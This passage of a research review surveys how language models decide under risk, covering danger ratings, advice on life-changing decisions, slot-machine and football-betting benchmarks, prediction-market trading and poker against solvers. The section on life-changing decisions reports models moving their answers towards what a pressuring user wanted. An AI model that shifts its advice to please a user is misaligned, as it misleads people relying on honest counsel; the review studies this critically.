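All six models acted more cautiously when they rated the danger higher. They were also fairly consistent. Among situations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about equally dangerous, it chose its most common category of action 99.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5.2 and 80.3% for Grok 4. Five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the other two (0.33), and with so few models that correlation could easily be chance.

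This can be consistent with RiskEval, where models' decisions didn't match their beliefs, because the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's actions follow from its own assessment of danger, but they didn't hold the danger constant and raise the penalty for a mistake. A model that always acts cautiously above a certain danger rating would look perfectly consistent in their test and would not respond to the penalty in RiskEval.

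Some of the consistency may also come from the design of the tasks. In the hospital task, the danger rating and the decision are both judgements of how ill the patient is, so they ought to agree. In the drone task, participants rated the danger after the flight. A model that had just hit several walls might call the environment dangerous for that reason, so its rating would reflect how the flight went rather than the belief that guided it.

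### Advice on life-changing decisions

A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner or invest their savings doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) wrote 100 such questions about relationships, jobs, children, moving abroad and investments. They put the questions to five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

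In one experiment, the models answered on a scale from yes to no, with "need more information" in the middle, and then faced pressure from the user. When the user had decided against something and wanted agreement, some models moved towards "no" in more than 70% of cases. The user's circumstances had not changed, so a model reasoning about the case had little reason to change its answer.

In another, the models wrote free answers and GPT-4o judged whether they were safe. The scores ran from 90.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for o4-mini, but they partly measure style, because GPT-4o was instructed to treat asking open questions as safe and prescribing one course of action as unsafe. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost points for telling users to leave clearly abusive relationships and for opposing clearly unsound investments, which are arguably the cases where firm advice is right. A model could score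 well by following the simple rule of never giving firm advice.

Cahyono and Subramanian's own figures give little support to their suggestion that the safest models are those that ask clarifying questions. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42.3% of its answers and scored 99.7%, while DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61.0% of its answers and had the second-lowest score. Models asked more questions as the scenarios became less clear-cut, with a rank correlation of 0.75, which is a better sign that they were attending to the case.

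In their last experiment, they looked for a representation of high stakes inside a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. As Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence, they subtracted the model's average activations on 50 low-stakes prompts from its average on 50 high-stakes ones. Adding this direction while the model answered everyday questions made its answers more hesitant, with more words like "carefully". Subtracting it on serious questions made the answers more direct.

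The printed examples suggest a more superficial explanation for this result, though it could also mean that the model represents high stakes internally and becomes more careful as a result. When asked whether a 20-minute walk or stretching was better, the unaltered model compared their benefits for the heart and for flexibility. With the high-stakes direction added, it advised the user to consider their long-term financial goals before buying a new laptop.

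## Repeated betting: slot machines and a football season

A model that gets an exam question wrong loses some points and starts the next question afresh, but a gambler who bets repeatedly from one pot of money has less to bet with after a large loss. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 55% of the time. Staking the whole pot every time maximises expected value, with an average gain of 10% per bet, but the first loss empties the pot, and the chance of winning ten bets in a row is only 0.25%.

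### The Kelly rule

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the standard solution in 1956. To make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler should stake the fraction

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the net odds, meaning the profit on a winning bet of one dollar. If f is zero or negative, the gambler shouldn't bet. For the even-money bet, r is 1, so f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, or 10% of wealth. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. After 55 wins and 45 losses, the gambler has about 1.65 times the starting amount, which is growth of about 0.5% per bet.

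Suppose the gambler has misjudged the bet and the true chance of winning is 0.50. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the same 10% stake shrinks the gambler's wealth by about 0.5% per bet in the long run. After 50 wins and 50 losses, about 60% is left. The bet is still fair, in that the average wealth of a large crowd of such gamblers wouldn't change, but a few very lucky people would hold most of the money.

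The rule therefore depends on an accurate estimate, and careful gamblers stake less than it recommends. Compared with the recommended stake, a 5% stake gives the gambler in this example three quarters of the growth if the estimate of 0.55 is right, and only a quarter of the shrinkage if the true chance is 0.50. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason.

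Under the formula, the fraction of the pot to bet should depend on the chance of winning and the odds. The result of the last bet changes the size of the pot, but it should change the fraction only if it contains information about the next bet.

### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each spin won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the net odds were 2 and the Kelly fraction was (2 × 0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05. The machine kept ten cents of every dollar on average, and the best policy was to stop before the first spin. (By "addiction" Lee and colleagues mean a pattern of betting that resembles the clinical criteria, not that a model craves anything.)

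The model started each game with $100 and played until it chose to stop or went bankrupt. In one version each bet was $10, and in the other the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. The prompt could include any combination of five additions: an invitation to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that there might be a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. That makes 32 prompts, and each model played 50 games with each prompt in each version.

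| | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average spins, $10 bets | Average spins, chosen bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $59.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $27.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $11.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $51.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $7.41 |
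| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $16.99 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, but part of that gap comes from the size of the fixed bets. A player with $100 who bets $10 at a time can't go bankrupt before the tenth spin, and the models stopped well before that on average. The near-zero bankruptcy rates in the first column are therefore weak evidence of restraint.

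Lee and colleagues also measured how the bet changed as a share of the balance. After one loss, the share rose by 58% on average when models chose their bets and by 10% when the bet was fixed. After one win, the share rose by 28% when models chose their bets and couldn't rise when the bet was fixed.

These figures overstate how much the models reacted, although they resemble a gambler chasing losses. Someone who bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from 30% of the balance to 43%, a rise of more than 40% with no increase in the bet. The averages also count every fall as zero, so a player who doubled or halved the share at random would appear to raise it by 50%. The rise after wins is harder to attribute to arithmetic, because a player with more money has to bet more dollars to increase the share, but random variation could still produce some of it.

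The models' written reasons are some evidence that they responded to irrelevant details. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had lost three times in a row, "which suggests a potential cold streak", although the spins were independent. Using a keyword search, Lee and colleagues found that five of the six models wrote about recovering losses more often when they could choose their bets.

### Why choosing the bet leads to bankruptcy

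Letting a model bet $5 to $100 gives it a choice and also allows much larger bets. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues tested three models, with all five additions in the prompt, in games where the model had to bet a fixed amount every spin and in games where it could bet anything up to that amount. When the amount was $70, free choice raised the bankruptcy rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger bets can't explain the increase, because the models bet less per spin when they could choose.

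But the GPT models often declined to play when the bet was fixed and large. GPT-4o-mini placed at least one bet in 96% of games when the fixed bet was $10 and in only 36% when it was $70. Higher stakes made it more cautious, much as some models in the gambling experiments became more cautious with millions of dollars. The odds were equally bad at $10, so this caution doesn't show that it was attending to the odds. When GPT-4o-mini could choose its bet, it played every game under all four maximum bet limits.

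The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, which played every game at the $70 maximum in both groups. On average, it bet $64.50 per spin for 2.9 spins when the bet was fixed, and $47.90 per spin for 5.9 spins when it could choose. It went bankrupt three times as often when it could choose, even though its bets were smaller.

Another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows where the change happens. In each row of the table, the model has one more freedom than in the row above.

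| How the bet was set | Bankrupt | Average bet | Average spins | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game required $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| The model chose once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| The model chose every spin, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
| The model chose every spin, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

Letting the model choose its bet again after every spin made an enormous difference, mainly because the model kept playing, while raising the maximum bet made none. A player who starts with $100 and loses a required $70 bet must risk the remaining $30 or stop, so stopping is an obvious choice. If the player can switch to a smaller bet, there is always one that seems affordable, and a long series of such bets usually ends badly in a game that keeps 10% of each. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the bankruptcies to betting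 again after a loss rather than to large bets.

That explanation doesn't cover about two fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's bankruptcies in the main experiment, which came from a single large first bet, before there were any losses to chase.

### Knowing the odds and stopping

Some prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning, which was enough for the models to calculate that they would lose money on average. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those stating both facts had a bankruptcy rate about 5 to 8 percentage points lower. The overall comparison hides this difference. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for four models, and all four went bankrupt at least as often when prompts stated both facts. But those prompts also tended to contain more of the other additions, and longer prompts led to more bankruptcies. The rate was 11.5% with no additions and 59.0% with all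 five.

Spelling out the conclusion worked better. Lee and colleagues told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 82% to 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. So Gemini and Gemma could act on the right conclusion when the prompt supplied it, but Llama often kept playing.

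Inviting the models to set their own targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% in a related game with several losing investments. The models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they had stated outright, which made the targets less useful for deciding when to stop.

Lee and colleagues also altered the activations of the two open-weight models, as Kumaran and colleagues did for confidence. Adding the direction that separated unusually bold bets from unusually cautious ones made both models bet a larger share of their balance. They could also use another direction to predict how aggressively a model would bet, but adding it had no effect on the bets. A direction that helps predict a model's risk-taking therefore may not control it.

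All six are small or older models, and none is a frontier model of December 2026.

### Choosing the right colour and the wrong stake

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported much more favorable results in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave three psychological tests to 360 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Most of the models matched or beat people on all three tests.

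In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses the colour of that box and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score at even money. The split between colours ranges from six and four to nine and one, so the chance of winning with the more common colour ranges from 0.6 to 0.9.

The models almost always chose the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't. But people adjusted their bets to the odds much more than the models did. They bet around 25% of their score when the split was six to four, and considerably more as the split became more lopsided. o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet around 90% whatever the split. Claude bet over 60% throughout, GPT-4o generally bet under 50%, and Gemini usually bet less than 30%, though it bet noticeably more when the odds were best.

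For an even-money bet with probability p of winning, the Kelly rule stakes 2p − 1 of the score, which is 20% at six to four, 40% at seven to three, 60% at eight to two and 80% at nine to one. In the hardest rounds, at six to four, people bet 25%, the closest option to the Kelly stake. Betting 90% in those rounds would shrink the score by about 41% per bet in the long run, because each loss leaves a tenth of the score and the player then needs four wins in a row to recover.

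Li and colleagues define the optimal strategy differently, as always choosing the more common colour and always betting 95%, the maximum allowed. This maximises the average score, which is a defensible aim in a short game where players don't need the winnings afterwards. By that standard o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 did very well, and they had the highest scores. But the test can't distinguish a model that worked out the best stake from one with a fixed habit of betting big. The flat stakes of GPT-4o and Claude are more informative because they fit neither aim. A player maximising the average score should bet the maximum, while one following Kelly should change the bet with the odds.

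In another of the three tests, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Most of the models sorted more cards correctly than people did, but four of the five usually made mistakes because they kept applying the old rule. People's mistakes were more often unrelated to the old rule.

These results are compatible with the slot machine study. A habit of always making another bet is the whole problem on the slot machine, but it does no harm in the Cambridge task, where every bet on the more common colour is favourable and the player has to keep playing.

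### A season of football bets

In both games, the odds are either stated or constant. In KellyBench, an agent has to estimate them itself, over hundreds of steps. Grady and colleagues work at General Reasoning, a London start-up according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). They simulated the 2023/24 English Premier League season and told each model to maximize the long-term growth of its money.

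Each run began with £220, which the paper rescales to £100,000. The agent had match results going back to 1993, player statistics, and past odds. It could write and run code but had no internet access. On each of 120 matchdays it saw the fixtures and bookmakers' odds, placed its bets, and then received the results and new statistics. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. The score was the change in the logarithm of wealth, which the Kelly rule maximises.

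Five models each played the season five times. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy.

| | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Forecast error above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
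| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

The last column uses log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On the bets the five models placed, every model's forecasts had a higher log loss than the probabilities implied by the odds. At fair odds, a gambler who stakes the full Kelly amount based on their own probabilities gains in the long run only if those probabilities have a lower log loss than the market's. Full Kelly staking on forecasts like these would therefore tend to lose money even without the bookmaker's margin.

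In the first match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the agent applied a correct staking rule to a bad estimate. Burnley, newly promoted, were at home to Manchester City, the champions, and a £1 bet on Burnley would return £8. The agent's statistical model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance. With net odds of 7, the Kelly fraction is (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7, or about 32%. The agent's code bet a quarter of that, £17. If it had used the 12.5% chance implied by the odds, the Kelly fraction would have been zero. Burnley lost, the agent's two other bets on the match also lost, and the agent was down £28 after one day.

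The agent in that run later worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win, rebuilt it to give more weight to the bookmakers' odds, and climbed from £135 back to £219. In other runs, Claude recognised that its forecasts for Burnley were implausible but bet on them anyway, reasoning that it should follow its model. A rule seems to have overridden the facts here, but the instructions required it. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy, not intuition, and threatened to confiscate their money if they didn't. They had a good reason, since the models might remember the real results. GPT-5.4 did recall that Burnley had lost 3–0, but set this aside.

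GLM-5 used something more like a rule of thumb. In one run, it noticed that Luton, another promoted team, had no earlier Premier League matches in the data, and correctly concluded that the apparent advantage in betting on Luton's matches wasn't real. It then added a rule to skip Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. In all, 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for promoted teams.

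### Staking code that never ran

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent set its stakes without Kelly or any other principled method. In seven, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it to place a bet. GPT-5.4 discussed Kelly at length but then used simpler rules, mostly betting a flat 4% to 8% of its money.

These are examples of what the literature calls a knowing-doing gap, but they don't all have the same cause. One Kimi K2.5 run wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake, then sent about fifty badly formatted commands in a row. One of them accidentally bet £251, 98% of the remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. This is a serious failure in an agent that handles money, but it doesn't show much about whether the model preferred a simple rule to a calculation. GPT-5.4's flat stakes are better evidence of that preference,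 because its code did run.

A flat stake may even be sensible when the estimates are unreliable, as Watson's simple covering rule was. The most profitable Claude run also supports caution. A mistake in Claude's code made its strategy appear to return 9,858% on past data, which could easily have led it to bet recklessly. Instead, it used a quarter of the Kelly stake, with a limit of 8% of its money, and ended up 21.5% ahead.

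The clearest case of a model adjusting its stakes to the evidence was a GPT-5.4 run that compared its forecasts with the closing odds, found them slightly worse, and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. The run did not make a profit. But an agent that did this all season would have risked £1.20 of its £220 and ended with a better return than any model in the study averaged.

### Losing to a market with a 5.3% margin

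Bookmakers set odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than 100%, and the excess is their margin. In the Burnley match, the odds implied chances of 12.5% for Burnley, 18.2% for a draw and 75.2% for Manchester City, which add up to 105.9%. The margin was about 5.3% across the season, so a gambler with no information beyond what the odds reflected would lose about five pence per pound bet. Someone who made 100 such bets, each with 4% of their money, would lose about 18% of it on average.

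An average loss of 8% or 11% therefore shows that the agents bet too much without an advantage, but it isn't evidence that they judged individual bets badly. The Premier League is among the most efficient betting markets in the world, and the closing odds can reflect information about team line-ups and late injuries that Grady and colleagues didn't give the agents. Bankruptcy is stronger evidence of excessive betting, because the agents could have kept their stakes to a penny whatever the margin was.

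The profitable runs don't show much skill either. GPT-5.4's best run made about £75 over the season, but a single £8.64 bet at long odds made a £78 profit. The ranking at the top is also unreliable. AI Directory reported that in the first version of the study, with three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11% and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%. With five runs per model, GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

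Grady and colleagues argue that the market can be beaten because a person with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% in a week-long attempt. But that person placed only 39 bets and, by their own model's estimates, had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. One season each is too little to show whether either person would beat the market over more seasons.

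Their evidence about the quality of the strategies is more convincing because it doesn't depend on match results. Experts from betting funds helped write a 52-point marking scheme that covers modelling, staking and adapting to change. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5%, the highest of the models, while the football modeller scored 73.1%. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers didn't raise its score, but giving it the marking scheme raised the score to 55.0%, with an average return of −0.7% over three runs. As with the slot machine, the model could use a good method when given one, but often didn't find it on its own.

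General Reasoning also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It hosts KellyBench on its own platform, along with three earlier seasons for training models, and the paper ends by calling for more environments of this kind. This interest is no reason to doubt the match results or the bankruptcies, but the marking scheme isn't fully public, so outsiders can't check how harsh it is.

### Trading with real money

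Later trials have used live prediction markets instead of past football matches. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six frontier models each traded $10,000 of real money on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%, according to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026). The same models traded for a month on another exchange, Polymarket, with very different results, so the losses on Kalshi may be largely due to that exchange and how the models traded there.

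Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, used a formula rather than the model to decide bet size. Four of the five researchers work at universities and one at Kalshi's research arm. In their live trial, in April and May 2026, Gemini 3 estimated probabilities and the formula set each position in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the price. The trial started with $200 and had $360.67 after 26 days, a gain of 80%. Leaving out the three best and three worst trades reduces the gain to 24%, so a few trades produced most of the profit. Gu and colleagues say they meant to test whether the method could survive real fees and thin markets, not to prove that it reliably makes a profit.

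They chose that formula over the Kelly rule because a gambler who follows Kelly can lose money on average when their estimates are wrong. In one of their examples, a market gives three outcomes chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is slightly closer to the truth than the market by the usual squared-error measure. But a gambler who follows Kelly using the forecaster's estimates bets only 4% of their money on the most likely outcome, and ends up with an average of 72% of what they started with.

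Gu and colleagues also replayed 94,453 forecasts by 18 models against past prices, assuming that the bets wouldn't move the market. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than the models in KellyBench, were slightly more accurate than the market, and betting on their forecasts with the proportional formula would have returned 29% and 27%. Full Kelly staking would have lost everything on Claude Fable 5's forecasts. On GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would have made more than ten times the original stake, but that figure is too uncertain to be meaningful.

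So some newer models can forecast better than the market, at least on these exchanges, and still lose everything with the wrong staking rule. *Beyond Forecasting* recommends fixing bet sizes and risk limits in ordinary code that the model can't override. The difference between the two Kalshi trials fits that advice but doesn't prove it right, because the trials used different models, dates and selections of markets. As *Beyond Forecasting* points out, a fair comparison would have both kinds of agent decide on the same markets at the same prices.

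## Poker and other games scored against strong play

Nobody knows how likely Burnley was to beat Manchester City, so researchers can't say exactly how bad a bet on Burnley was. Some games avoid this problem. In two-player poker, a program can compute a very strong strategy for every hand and every sequence of bets, and researchers can compare a model's habits with what that strategy does in each position.

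### Pot odds and bluffs

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up between rounds of betting. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. When an opponent bets, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 50 in the last round. Calling costs 50 and can win 150. If p is the chance that the caller has the better hand, the expected gain from calling is

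p × 150 − (1 − p) × 50,

which is positive when p is above 50/(150 + 50), or 25%. Players call this price the pot odds. Someone with a 30% chance should call, even though they will usually lose. If the opponent bets 200 into the same pot, the threshold rises to 200/(300 + 200), or 40%, and a player with the same 30% chance should fold. A rule that looks only at the cards will get one of these two decisions wrong.

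Pot odds also determine how often to bluff. If a quarter of a player's 50-chip bets are bluffs, an opponent whose hand beats only the bluffs breaks even by calling. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling, and if the player bluffs less, the opponent can safely fold every time. A strong strategy therefore needs the right mix of good and bad hands for each bet. Programs called solvers compute these mixes for the whole game to approximate equilibrium play, which no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game.

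Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that ChatGPT tended to follow, which was to bluff with a huge bet when its hand needed one more card to become strong and the card didn't come. A bluff the size of the pot has to succeed half the time to break even, and one twice that size has to succeed two thirds of the time. An opponent who notices the habit can call these bluffs.

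### Eight models against equilibrium programs

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in two games. Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck, while limit Texas hold'em uses the full deck but fixes the size of the bets. Each model played 100 hands against each of four programs. One program in each game aimed for equilibrium play: CFR+ in Leduc, and DeepCFR, a neural network version, in limit hold'em. CFR+ builds its strategy by playing against itself many times and shifting towards the actions that would have won more.

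All eight models lost to both equilibrium programs. In Leduc, the losses ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for Qwen2.5-3B. In limit hold'em, they ranged from 57.5 to 323.5. A single hand could move up to 14 chips in Leduc and 99 in limit hold'em, so the smaller losses could easily be bad luck. Some models did well against the other programs, which had learned by reinforcement learning without solving for an equilibrium. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 41.5 and 60.5 chips against two of them in Leduc. (The paper's text credits GPT-4o with those two results, but its table gives them to GPT-4.1-mini.)

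Dai and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. In one hand, GPT-4o's reasoning described a king and a ten of different suits as weak and favored folding. A calculator gave the hand about 60% equity, its average share of the pot if the betting stopped and the remaining cards were dealt. That figure is consistent with an opponent who could hold any two cards and would be lower against one who had raised. But the hand is clearly above average in a two-player game. Folding it is more reasonable at a table of nine, where at least one of the eight opponents is likely to hold something better. GPT-4o may have applied advice written for larger tables.

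To see how common such errors were, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 reasoning traces per model from 0 to 2 on three measures. The table gives the results for Leduc. Higher scores are better throughout.

| | Avoids crude heuristics | Gets the facts right | Acts on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
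| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Dai and colleagues give an example of a knowing-doing gap, in which Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a three and a ten and then raised. But in both Leduc and limit hold'em, every model scored higher on acting on its reasoning than on any other measure. The models usually did what they had argued for, and errors in their reasoning were the bigger problem.

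These scores need some caution because twenty traces is a small sample and GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning as well as the other models'. A judge that misreads a poker hand will also miss the same mistake in another model's trace. Dai and colleagues found high agreement between the judge and human raters, but a trace that uses professional vocabulary could still look less heuristic without leading to better play.

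Researchers trained a model on about 5,000 expert poker decisions with written explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward moves closer to a solver's. The explanations became more professional, but the play remained uncompetitive. Their successful approach, ToolPoker, has the model call a solver, take the recommended action and explain it. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports a similar problem in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Models can write fluent and accurate commentary while choosing actions with the wrong frequencies. Guidance based on solver data reduced the total gap between the models' frequencies and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100, which is equivalent to going from choosing the wrong action about 11% of the time to about 5%.

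### Five thousand hands against a much stronger opponent

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, ran a larger test on newer models. They work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker study software, and the models played the company's own program. The company has an interest in making that program look strong, but the program had beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. A strong professional typically wins about 5 per 100.

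Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The researchers adjusted the results for luck, which made each hand about as informative as ten unadjusted hands.

| | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
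| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Program that acts at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. The later GPT models did much better, but they still lost at about the same rate as Slumbot had. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning setting from high to extra high more than tripled the cost without clearly changing the result.

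Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused hands of one suit with hands of two suits about 2% of the time. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as though it held a king and a queen that matched nothing on the table. A decision based on the wrong cards can follow sensibly from the reasoning and still be terrible.

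Other losses had to do with strategy. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and the opponent raised, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. Raising again with a strong hand is an intuitive rule, but it tips off an observant opponent to what GPT-5.3 holds. Provost and colleagues argue that the models try to find the best action for their particular hand without considering the other hands they might hold in the same position. This makes poker an unusual test of situation-specific reasoning, because the situation includes what the opponent can infer, and a player who considers only their own cards will be too predictable.

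The benchmark doesn't fully penalise that predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play picks each option a third of the time. Against such an opponent, a player who always chooses rock breaks even, although anyone who noticed could beat them every round. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents either, so it penalises a model for choosing a worse action, but not for choosing equally good actions in the wrong proportions. The models might do considerably worse against an equally skilled opponent that looked for patterns.

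### Models against each other

Matches between models show which is stronger but not how close any of them is to equilibrium. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9.

Grok 4 came third with a gain of 27.1, although against GTO Wizard's program it did little better than a player who always folds. The two tests used different prompts and stack sizes, but Grok 4's style probably also contributed to the difference in results. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 reraised 57% of the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Constant aggression can win a lot from players who respond badly to it. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

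With only two players, the forced bets come round so often that playing most hands is sensible, so a very high rate of raising is not necessarily a sign of a crude rule. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time when it could open the betting, which looks like a policy of raising with anything, but GPT-5.2 did so 92% of the time and won the tournament. The difference between the best and worst models must therefore lie largely in their later decisions, and average rates can't show whether those decisions depended on the right details.

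A model can win the most chips in a poker tournament without playing the best. *Poker Arena* (2026) compared seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came fifth on the average of nine measures of play, such as how well it sized its bets. Letting models remember earlier sessions helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference for Claude.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent ranking, based on poker data up to 8 October. GPT-6 Astra leads with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417, GPT-5.5 with 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 379. GPT-6 Astra's 27-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it should win about 54% of their matches. The ratings don't measure how any of these models would do against a solver, and the data predate Claude Fable 5.2.

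### Guidance chosen for the position

Language models can explain pot odds and bluffing well, but they play poker much worse than their explanations would suggest. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) attribute much of this gap to the difficulty of choosing which principle to apply. For example, the shared cards may favour a bet, the pot odds a call, and the opponent's earlier bets a fold. A model that understands all three considerations can still give priority to the wrong one.

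PokerSkill handles part of that choice in ordinary code. Before each decision, a program reads the cards and the betting history, classifies the position, and picks the relevant passages from a library of guidance. Experienced players wrote the library, which covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. For example, if the opponent has called two bets and then checks in the last round, they probably don't have a very strong hand, according to the guidance, because they would usually have raised earlier with one. The program also rules out actions it classifies as unreasonable, and the model chooses among the rest.

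This cut every model's losses to GTO Wizard's program:

| | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

The figures are big blinds per 100 hands. The improvement for Opus 4.7 is uncertain because its second result is imprecise, but the other two improvements are large. All three models did better with PokerSkill than Slumbot had against the same program, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had already lost slightly less than Slumbot without any help.

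Li and colleagues believe that the models already had the knowledge and needed help applying it. The result fits that account, and it resembles the finding that models that overlooked a hidden constraint could often use it once the prompt stated it. But comparing PokerSkill with an ordinary prompt doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right principle, because PokerSkill also helps in other ways. Its code reads the cards correctly, which the models sometimes fail to do. Its tables list how often to play each starting hand, and a model may never have learned those frequencies accurately. It also blocks some of the worst actions.

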